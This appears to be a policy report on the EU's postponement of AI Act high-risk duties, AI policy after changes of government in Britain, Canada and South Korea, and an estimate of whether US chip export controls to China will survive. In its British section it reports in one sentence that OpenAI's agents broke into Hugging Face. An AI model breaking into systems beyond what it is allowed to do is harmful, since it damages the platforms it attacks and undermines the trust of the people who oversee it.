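A company can decide that its own hiring or credit system does only minor or preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk. The registration duty matters because it makes public which companies have claimed this exemption. The final law keeps the register, but companies no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. They must still document those reasons and show them to authorities on request.

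Negotiators also added two bans that the Commission had not proposed, both effective from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company breaks either ban if it designs a system to produce such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and the company has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this.

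Other additions reduced companies' duties. The AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger people. Smaller companies got simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

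The delay left much of the act unaffected. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that 2 August 2026 remained the start date for provisions without a date of their own. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the new law as a broad pause. The new law also gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, detailed powers to inspect and fine companies that build AI systems on their own models.

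### The evidence for a delay

The Commission was right that much of the support was missing, though this was partly its own fault. Its proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines that it was still preparing. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft when the new law appeared in July 2026. The national governments that approved the delay had also been late in appointing their own authorities. The companies' difficulty was still real, since they could not write the guidelines or appoint the authorities themselves.

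The cost estimates are much weaker evidence. The Commission projected that the whole proposal would save €297.2–433.2 million, or at most about one euro per EU resident. This total combines the delay with simpler paperwork and other changes, so it does not show how much the delay alone would save.

The broader economic argument came from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. His 2024 report on European competitiveness argued that Europe was falling behind the United States in advanced technology, partly because of heavy and overlapping digital rules. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act until its drawbacks were better understood. But he also blamed fragmented markets and a shortage of private investment, which a delay would not fix. The high-risk duties had not yet applied to any company, so they could not explain a gap that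 had opened years earlier, although the prospect of them may have discouraged some investment. Draghi's report supports simplifying EU rules in general, but it does not show that postponing these duties would make European companies more competitive.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares policy options before proposing a law. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and wrote that there were no options "that could meaningfully be tested and compared". That is hard to accept, because it could have compared delays of different lengths, a delay limited to the duties that depended on standards, or its flexible start date with the fixed dates negotiators chose six months later. By the time anyone could have insisted on a study, it was "too late for a proper assessment", according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and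 AI Omnibus*.

The Commission published a staff paper on the expected effects and a summary of its consultations instead of an assessment. Its last call for evidence drew 513 responses on the whole package of digital reforms and closed five weeks before the proposal appeared. The Commission reported broad support for simpler rules. It also wrote that the proposal would not change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the duties and the systems they covered would stay the same. That reasoning leaves out the delay, during which people would not have the protection of those duties.

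### The Ombudsman and the data protection authorities

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, criticised the Commission for rushing other proposals. The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making* reports that she found maladministration in how it handled three of them, which covered companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. According to the Ombudsman, the complainants objected that the Commission had skipped impact assessments by claiming urgency. SGI Europe reports that officials had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment internally on the sustainability proposal, instead of the usual ten days.

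Those findings did not cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission's excuse was that an assessment would be pointless, rather than a lack of time. But the findings show that the missing AI assessment was part of a wider habit of skipping assessments.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) examined the AI proposal in a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026. They supported easing implementation but insisted that this must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB, *114th Plenary meeting*, 2026). They wanted to keep the registration duty, companies' responsibility for their staff's knowledge of AI, and the strict limit on using sensitive data, according to Mondaq's *EDPB, EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation*. The final law largely followed them on registration and sensitive data, and partly on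 staff knowledge.

### Were the missing standards a good reason to wait?

Supporters of the delay argue that companies cannot meet technical duties until it is clear what those duties require in practice. Before then, they say, companies would spend money on compliance work that a later standard might make useless, and authorities in different countries might interpret the same duty differently. The new law's preamble gives this as the reason for the delay, and adds that the late arrival of standards and authorities threatened the duties' "effective entry into application".

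Critics reply that the delay rewards the people who held up the standards. Company experts do much of the drafting in Europe's standards bodies, so the businesses that will have to comply also influence how soon the standards are finished. Until the rules apply, someone rejected for a job by a faulty system has to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data. The critics' suspicion is reasonable, but the drafting could also be slow because the subject is new and many parties have to agree. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman is examining how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability when AI standards are developed, and her inquiry may reveal more.

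One test of these arguments is whether the delay depended on the standards. In the Commission's version, it partly did. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that enough support was ready, the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied from 1 July. Negotiators removed this link, which was the only one to the standards, and made the Commission's latest possible dates the actual ones. Under the final law, the duties for stand-alone systems will start on 2 December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

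This weakens the supporters' case, because a delay meant only to wait for standards should end when the standards are ready. Supporters can answer that companies need a date they can plan around, and that the Commission might have declared the support ready too early. The fixed dates also answer part of the critics' objection, because standards committees can no longer prolong the delay by working slowly unless lawmakers agree to postpone the duties again.

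Missing standards are also a stronger reason for delay for some systems than for others. Under EU product laws, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid an outside inspection if it follows harmonised standards. The new law allows this for a product containing high-risk AI only if standards or official specifications cover the AI duties too. Among stand-alone systems, only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can need an outside inspector. Developers of hiring and credit systems check their own compliance, so a shortage of inspectors did not stop them from doing so. Yet the law delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months and those for AI built into products by 12. It also postponed some duties that depend little on engineering standards, such as assessing effects on people's rights.

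### Systems that will stay exempt

Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends, because the AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market when those duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the new law, a company that sells a single unit before the start date can keep selling the same model afterwards without complying.

By moving the start date, the EU therefore also exempted stand-alone systems launched during the additional 16 months. A company could launch a hiring system in November 2027 and still sell it unchanged in 2032, free of duties that would have applied under the original timetable. Even exempt systems must comply by 2 August 2030 if they are intended for public authorities. Software companies update their products often, so many private systems will eventually lose the exemption through a major redesign,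 but the exemption gives developers a reason to avoid such redesigns or to describe them as minor.

The EU could have postponed the duties without giving a lasting exemption to systems launched during the delay, for example by requiring those systems to comply once the delay ended. The late standards did not justify the exemption.

By the definitions used here, some delay was evidence-led, because the Commission published reasons to think the duties would not work as intended in August 2026. The Commission did not justify making companies' start date independent of the standards, or postponing duties that did not need the standards. Those two changes and the wider lasting exemption were dilution. The machinery change is harder to classify until the Commission writes the replacement requirements. If they are as strict as the old ones and start on time, they will replace the AI Act's safeguard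 with another. The two new bans increased protection, but against different harms from those the postponed duties address.

### How much did elections matter?

The European Parliament election of June 2024 strengthened parties on the right, and the Commission that took office that December made lighter regulation a priority. Both changes probably made the delay easier to pass. The election does less to explain why the Commission had grounds to propose it, because the standards would have been late whoever had won, and von der Leyen led the Commission before and after the vote.

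A change of national government may have had a more specific effect. AI Law Wiki attributes the machinery exemption to lobbying by the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who took office in May 2025. But a wiki is weak evidence, and Germany's large machinery industry would have had the same interest in an exemption under his predecessor.

The United States also pressed Europe to loosen its rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that June CAISI was instructed to resist burdensome foreign rules. Yet the amending law kept the duties on general-purpose models, although American companies develop many of the leading ones. It also gave the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models. American pressure may have encouraged the Commission to propose a delay, but it had little visible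 effect on the details.

The delay needed the agreement of many actors, which limited what any one of them could achieve. Besides the Commission and a majority in Parliament, at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, had to support the change. If they had failed to agree before 2 August 2026, the original duties for stand-alone systems would have applied. Supporters of the delay so had to win over members who wanted to keep the protections, which probably helps explain why registration survived and the new bans were added. By contrast, the US Commerce Department suspended the AI Diffusion Rule with only a press release.

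The EU kept the high-risk duties and did not change the list of stand-alone high-risk uses. But bargaining among so many actors did not always favour protection, since it also produced the machinery exemption, the narrower definition of a safety component and the latest start dates the Commission had contemplated.

Both new dates fall before the next European Parliament election, in 2029. Another postponement before then would need the consent of the same Parliament that approved this one and of national governments, some of which may have changed, since France and other countries vote in 2027.

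## AI laws under new governments in Britain, Canada and South Korea

Britain, Canada and South Korea have changed leaders since July 2024, and each new government inherited AI safety policy at a different legal stage. Britain had an institute but no law, Canada had a bill, and South Korea had a statute not yet in force.

| Country | What the new leader inherited | Change of power | Position in early December 2026 |
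|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute, with no statute behind it | Conservatives to Labour, July 2024; new Labour prime minister, July 2026 | Institute kept and renamed; no law on frontier AI |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill in committee until January 2025 | New Liberal prime minister, March 2025 | Bill not revived; narrower bill on chatbots introduced |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act, passed but not yet in effect | People Power Party to Democratic Party, June 2025 | In force, with fines suspended |

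### Britain keeps its institute

Britain's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced AI models. It grew out of a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025.

Ministers wanted AISI to concentrate on national security and crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They gave it a new team, shared with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse. They also said it would not work on freedom of speech, and critics noticed that bias was missing from its stated priorities. The new focus did not release companies from any duty, because AISI had no power to impose duties. The US government similarly narrowed its own institute's focus four months later.

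The testing continued. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, including their skill in hacking, chemistry and biology.

AISI is also well funded by international standards. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the US centre's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, which implies about $80 million a year for AISI. The 2026 Budget added £500 million for AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The announcement did not give AISI's share.

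AISI's weakness is that developers can refuse to cooperate. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to test Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Trump administration then blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing such models. By 12 October AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could require developers to provide access, but it could not stop the American government from forbidding American companies to comply.

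### The bill that Labour promised

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to set binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to legislate. More than two years later, it had not introduced a bill.

By February 2026 the government's position had changed. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the AI minister said that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan, 2026). A hospital using AI would answer to the health regulators, for example. This was close to the Conservatives' position in 2023, when they proposed neither a dedicated AI regulator nor a new statute, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. "Vast majority" leaves room for a few exceptions, which are the systems the manifesto had promised to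 regulate.

Andy Burnham replaced the previous Labour prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the science and technology department and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at Cabinet. Also in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The government's AI update three days later listed no frontier AI bill.

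On 14 September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single AI regulator (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). It found that British regulators could not test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones.

Narayan answered in October that he planned to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

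Ministers soon went further than she had expected. They added a clause that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes it, Britain could get compulsory testing without the bill that Labour promised. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed separate amendments to give AISI statutory powers. The government was resisting another peer's proposal for a single cyber regulator, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

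These piecemeal changes did not satisfy the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, where Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment and of any duty on developers to report incidents. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could then pause high-risk training and suspend services.

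On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". He promised a Cabinet committee on AI and an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He asked companies to be open about risks and said the government would pass the cyber bill, but his office's announcement did not include a frontier AI bill.

### Canada lets its bill lapse

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The most serious offences would have carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. But the bill left "high-impact" to be defined in later regulations, and critics complained that Parliament could not tell what it was being asked to control.

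The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and the governor general prorogued Parliament, which ended the session. This stopped AIDA for reasons unrelated to AI. The House of Commons could have restored the bill in a new session, but Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau in March, called an election before Parliament returned. The election ruled out restoring the bill, and Carney's Liberals, who won in April, did not reintroduce it.

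In June 2025, in his first speech as Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and too little on the economic benefits of AI. He also argued that it was hard for Canada to act alone because the United States and China did not want constraints. He said Canada would still regulate AI, but in steps.

Neither reason was evidence that AI had become less risky or that AIDA would not have worked. The argument against acting alone has some force for the most powerful models, because foreign companies build most of them and could keep them out of a small market. It has much less force for a system that rejects job applicants in Toronto, because a Canadian law could protect those applicants whatever the United States and China did.

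The first step towards AI regulation came a year later with Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, which would give companies that run AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users who mention suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian AI safety group, welcomed the bill but said its effectiveness would depend on the details. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*, reports that the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown wants stronger measures against chatbots that flatter their users. The bill is much narrower than AIDA, which could also have covered hiring and credit systems.

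Canada's other AI safeguards are weaker. The federal government keeps a public register of the AI systems it uses. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a study that found the register lets people see these systems but gives them no way to challenge a decision.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government launched in November 2024, also survived. In December 2026 Solomon gave it C$2 million for cybersecurity research, days after the government disclosed an attack on federal systems (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). By then he was urgently calling for a global AI safety board.

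### South Korea's statute and its suspended fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by 260 votes to 1. Twelve days earlier, the assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol of the conservative People Power Party over his brief imposition of martial law. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election to replace him in June 2025, and the act took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026.

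Lee's party held a majority in the Assembly and had voted for the act before he took office, so repealing it would have meant abandoning the party's own work.

The act supports the AI industry and imposes some duties. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI or with high-impact AI, which includes systems used in health care, hiring and lending. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce their risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and it applies only to companies that fail to give the required notice, fail to appoint a representative, or ignore an official order to correct a violation.

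Before the act took effect, the science ministry announced that it would not impose these fines for at least a year. It would also investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. It said companies needed time to prepare for the new rules.

Some of this is a reasoned transition. The duties are already legally binding, and a company that launches a system during the grace period gets no lasting exemption, unlike under the EU's postponement. Companies also had difficulty with the definition of high-impact AI. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that they were still raising concerns about the criteria six months after the act took effect. It would be unfair to fine a lender for not telling customers about high-impact AI if the lender could not work out whether its system qualified.

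That reasoning does not extend to the other duties. A chatbot company knows that its product is generative AI, and a foreign provider can appoint a representative without further guidance. Both also had a year to prepare, because the Assembly set the whole act to take effect a year after its promulgation. Suspending fines for these duties therefore weakened the act without a comparable justification.

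The limit on investigations matters more than the lost fines. A $20,000 penalty would hardly affect a large AI company, but the ministry could learn from routine inspections which companies were ignoring the law and which did not understand it. Without that information, it will have to decide when to end the grace period based largely on what companies choose to report.

By this report's definitions, the grace period is evidence-led only for duties that depend on unclear criteria, if at all, and is dilution for the rest. It can end no earlier than January 2027. If the ministry clarifies the criteria and still extends the grace period, the case for calling it a transition will be much weaker.

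### What happens if a new government does nothing

The three cases differ in what a new government had to do to keep or remove the policy. South Korea's act would take effect unless the Assembly changed it. In April 2025 a Democratic Party lawmaker proposed suspending its regulatory duties for three years, but the Assembly did not pass the necessary amendment in time. Canada's AIDA had already lapsed, so Carney's government could abandon it by not reintroducing it, without a vote or a formal announcement.

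An institute continues as long as ministers keep funding it, but a bill has no staff, budget or legal force until it passes. This helps to explain why the British and Canadian institutes survived without a statute, while AIDA did not survive even though it had reached a parliamentary committee.

The party behind a measure was a poor guide to whether it survived. Britain's Labour government kept an institute the Conservatives had founded but failed to deliver its own AI bill, and Canada's Liberals dropped their own party's bill. In South Korea, both Lee's party and the conservatives had voted for the AI Basic Act, so his victory did not bring an opponent of the law to power. None of these cases shows what happens when a party inherits an AI law it campaigned against.

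The policies that survived also put lighter burdens on companies. AIDA would have allowed fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue, whereas South Korea's maximum was about $20,000 and the institutes imposed no duties. Governments may therefore have kept whatever business could tolerate. Three cases are too few to separate this explanation from the effect of legal stage, and both may have contributed. A statute with heavy penalties would have been a better test, but none of the three countries had passed one.

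### Was it the turn towards investment?

A rival explanation is that in 2025 these governments all cared more about attracting AI investment than about controlling AI, whatever the legal position. They certainly wanted the investment. In January 2025 a Labour minister told the House of Commons that Britain had attracted more than £25 billion for AI since Labour took office, according to a record on the website of Conservative MP John Whittingdale. Lee campaigned on a promise of 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) in public and private AI investment.

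Canada's change of priorities is especially clear. Its AI strategy of June 2026 started with C$2.7 billion, and the government is taking a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in the AI company Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Solomon sums up the strategy as trust, talent, compute, capital and customers (Imprint's *Federal Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation talks jobs and AI* (2026)), and of these only trust has much to do with safety.

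The pressure for investment helps explain why Canada did not revive AIDA, since Solomon contrasted regulation with economic benefits. It also fits South Korea's suspension of fines. Many people there feared that the act would hold back the industry, a worry that Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Passes World's First AI Laws*, takes seriously. But investment pressure cannot explain why AIDA lapsed, because the bill had been in Parliament for two and a half years when a leadership crisis ended the session in the first week of 2025. Nor does it explain why South Korea let its duties take effect while Canada abandoned its own, since the pressure was strong in both countries. A better explanation is that South Korea's duties were already law and could be removed only by a vote, while Canada's were still in a bill.

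The events of 2026 are even harder to explain by investment alone, because Britain and Canada proposed AI laws while still courting the industry. Britain committed £1.6 billion to its own AI industry and then proposed powers to inspect AI companies. Canada introduced its chatbot bill in the same month as its investment strategy.

In Britain, the timing points to AI incidents instead. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, called AI a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he took office. Narayan announced his plans after the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Burnham took personal charge after AISI warned him about AI that can improve itself and after a cyberattack disrupted the department that pays benefits. He said AI tools had enabled the attack. No election took place in the four months between his early lack of interest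 and his warning to MPs.

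## Would US chip controls survive the next election? A worked estimate

The next US president takes office on 20 January 2029. There is perhaps a three-in-four chance that the United States will keep the most powerful AI chips out of China until at least a year after that. Most of the risk comes from what the present government might do before the inauguration.

### What the November 2026 elections changed

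Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats take over in January 2027, but Trump remains president for two more years and keeps control of the Commerce Department.

Democrats will therefore run the committees but cannot easily change export law. They normally need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

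Democrats can investigate without Republican help. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has promised inquiries into the administration and Nvidia's leadership. House Democrats are already asking whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has raised Nvidia's reported $25 million gift towards the White House ballroom. He says it came months before officials approved H200 sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Officials who expect a subpoena may hesitate to relax the controls again, although such inquiries cannot change a rule.

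Some opponents of tighter controls predicted that a Democratic victory would help China. In January 2026 the activist Laura Loomer warned that a House led by Hakeem Jeffries could "greenlight" chip sales (Newsmax, *GOP Rift*, 2026). After the election Jeffries instead pressed for export controls in the annual defence bill (Hindustan Times, *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*).

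### What the four chip bills would do

| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and gives Congress notice before Commerce licenses weaker ones | Reportedly in the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad | Reportedly in the final defence bill |
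| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then extends US controls to their companies | Reportedly in the final defence bill, with softer limits on servicing machines |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license the remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House in January 2026 |

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, would write into law which data-centre chips China cannot buy. Commerce would have to refuse every application to export a chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more. That figure matches the ceiling in the January 2026 rule, so the bill would ban Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the H200. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban would start at 4,800 TPP, or as low as 1,600 TPP for chips that pack enough processing power into a small area, so Nvidia could not sell China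 a new chip designed to fall just under the 21,000 limit.

Commerce could still license weaker chips such as the H200, but only 30 days after sending two congressional committees the application and its supporting analysis. Officials would have to certify that the buyer does not and will not help China's military or intelligence services. The April text would also cancel existing licences. It treats Hong Kong as part of China and covers transfers within a country, so companies would apparently need new licences to move the H200s now held in Hong Kong to the mainland.

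Commerce could not issue new licences until it had given Congress a national AI strategy. The strategy would have to estimate how many AI chips China can make and assess whether it would make fewer if it had access to American ones. BIS offered neither finding when it relaxed the rules in January.

Representative Brian Mast's version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would also let Congress block a licence by passing a joint resolution within the 30 days. Lawfare compares this to congressional oversight of arms sales. That precedent suggests the check would be weak, because the president can veto the resolution. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

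The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick opposed it, and a third Republican, Darrell Issa, voted present after arguing that Congress "is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The two parties agreed about Blackwell chips, but the committee split along party lines in rejecting an amendment that declared H200 sales a danger to national security.

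### What the fiscal 2027 defence act is likely to contain

By early December Congress had not passed the defence act, and negotiators had not published its final text. The House had approved its version by 219 votes to 206 in July. Senate Democrats had refused to open debate on the Senate version because of the war with Iran and the bill's cost, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A proposed Senate amendment included chip provisions, but the House version had nothing comparable, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

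On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that his was the last consent the negotiators needed. The Remote Access Security Act is not among them, but the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad.

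The package will probably pass. Congress has approved a defence act every year for more than half a century, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the chip measures. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution predicts that Trump will have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the military funding. West is too confident, since Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 and Congress had to override him. Negotiators also removed the GAIN AI Act from last year's bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. That act would have given American buyers priority. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing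 at up to 65%. His estimate appeared on the day of Scott's agreement, which made passage more likely. The calculation below uses 85%.

Accounts differ on how long the ban would last. Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent, while Eastland reports "at least 18 months". Both could be right. The April text has no end date for the ban, but 24 months after Commerce submits its strategy, BIS could change the performance limits by publishing a notice. BIS would have to find that the change would not harm national security, win a majority on a committee of executive agencies, and consult Congress, though it would not need Congress's consent. *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks's office republished in July, describes a cut in the ban from two years to 18 months. If negotiators only shortened the waiting period, the ban would remain in law, but BIS could raise the performance limits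 far enough to release Blackwell chips.

If the 18 months start when Trump signs the act in December 2026, they end in June 2028. If they start when Commerce submits the strategy, they end before the inauguration as long as Commerce submits it by mid-July 2027. Commerce has a reason to hurry, because it cannot approve H200 sales until it submits the strategy. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* suggests that the act could make it harder for future administrations to loosen the limits. But by January 2029 the next president could probably loosen them without a vote in Congress.

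### From a base rate to an estimate

For this estimate, the control survives if, until 20 January 2030, the United States keeps refusing to let China buy chips of 21,000 TPP or more. If officials raise the threshold and Blackwell sales begin, the control has failed, even if those sales still formally require a licence.

The next step is to identify the legal instrument and who can undo it. The present ban rests on BIS rules and licensing policy, which the administration can change without public comment. If the defence act passes, Congress would also have to agree to any change made before the waiting period ends.

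The best available base rate comes from executive orders, which presidents can change alone, as they can chip controls. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the next presidential term. That figure excludes amendments, such as raising the threshold in a chip control. In a separate set of orders, presidents altered half and revoked 31%, so we multiply 11% by 50/31 to get about an 18% chance of any change during the term. New presidents tend to act early, so we assume that half the changes come in the first year, the only year this estimate covers, which gives a chance of about 9%.

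The base rate then needs adjusting for this control:

- **Agreement between the parties.** Both parties support keeping Blackwell chips from China, so reduce the risk by a third.
- **Organised interests.** Nvidia and other chip companies would gain a large market, so increase it by half.
- **Age.** The China controls will be six years old at the inauguration. They have survived one change of party but are still young for a law, so leave the risk alone.
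- **Allied support.** European leaders object to the MATCH Act's limits on equipment, but the chip ban depends mainly on American companies. Leave the risk alone here too.

The first two adjustments cancel out, since 9% × 2/3 × 3/2 is still 9%, or roughly 10%. The size of each adjustment is a judgement, because nobody has measured these effects for technology controls.

This estimate still omits the 25 months from December 2026 to the inauguration, when the present government could release the chips itself. That government loosened limits on chip sales to China twice in its first year. Mint reports that before the H200 decision, the secretaries of state and the treasury were preparing a stricter policy and thought Trump agreed with it. Then Huang called the president, and the White House dropped the stricter policy.

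Trump has repeatedly opposed selling Blackwell chips to China, but his administration defended H200 sales by saying the chip was generations old. Nvidia is already selling Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, so by 2028 officials could make the same argument for Blackwell. If the ban stays in agency rules, a 40% chance of relaxation before the inauguration seems reasonable.

### Three scenarios

All the probabilities in this table are illustrative:

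| Where the ban rests | Chance of relaxation before the inauguration | Chance of relaxation in the following year | Chance of survival to January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rules | 40% | 10% | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% |
| Statute with a presidential waiver | 30% | 10% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% |
| Statute without a waiver | 5% | 5% | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% |

A waiver lets a president set aside a statutory ban, usually by declaring that doing so serves the national interest. Requiring one is a modest safeguard because it makes the president take public responsibility. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, American satellites needed waivers to fly on Chinese rockets, and presidents of both parties granted them. The 1999 law that returned satellites to strict control gave presidents no such discretion, and it outlasted two changes of party in the White House.

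If the defence bill works as described above, it would act at first like a statute without a waiver and later like one with a waiver. We assume a 5% chance of relaxation during the first 18 months. A 30% risk spread over 25 months comes to about 10% for the seven months left before the inauguration. With another 10% for the following year, the chance of survival is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or 77%.

If there is an 85% chance that the bill becomes law, and the ban otherwise stays in agency rules, the overall estimate is 0.85 × 77% + 0.15 × 54%, or about 74%.

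### Which assumption moves the answer most

The present government's behaviour has the largest effect on the estimate. Under agency rules, raising the chance that it relaxes the ban from 20% to 60% cuts the ban's chance of survival from 72% to 36%. Raising the chance that the next president relaxes it from 5% to 20% cuts survival only from 57% to 48%. By this method, whether the presidency changes party in 2028 changes the estimate by about two percentage points.

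The most important detail in the defence bill is BIS's power to change the threshold. Without that power, the chance of survival would be about 90% instead of 77%. Readers of the final text should therefore look for that clause before counting the chips on the banned list.

The 2028 election could matter much more for the H200. Meeks introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban its sale to China, and the committee's Democrats wanted to condemn such sales outright. A Democratic president might well tighten the limit on H200 sales. The basic licence requirement for advanced chips is the control most likely to survive, because even the January 2026 relaxation kept it. BIS's remote-access rule is less secure because it is only weeks old, it came from a divided administration, and BIS's authority to issue it is open to challenge. Congress could settle BIS's authority by passing the remote-access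 language in the defence bill.

### What a later reversal could still change

The scenarios above count a ban that Trump lifts as a failure, but a new president could restore it. If there is a 30% chance of that, then under agency rules the chance that a ban is in force in January 2030 would rise by 0.40 × 30%, or 12 points, from 54% to 66%.

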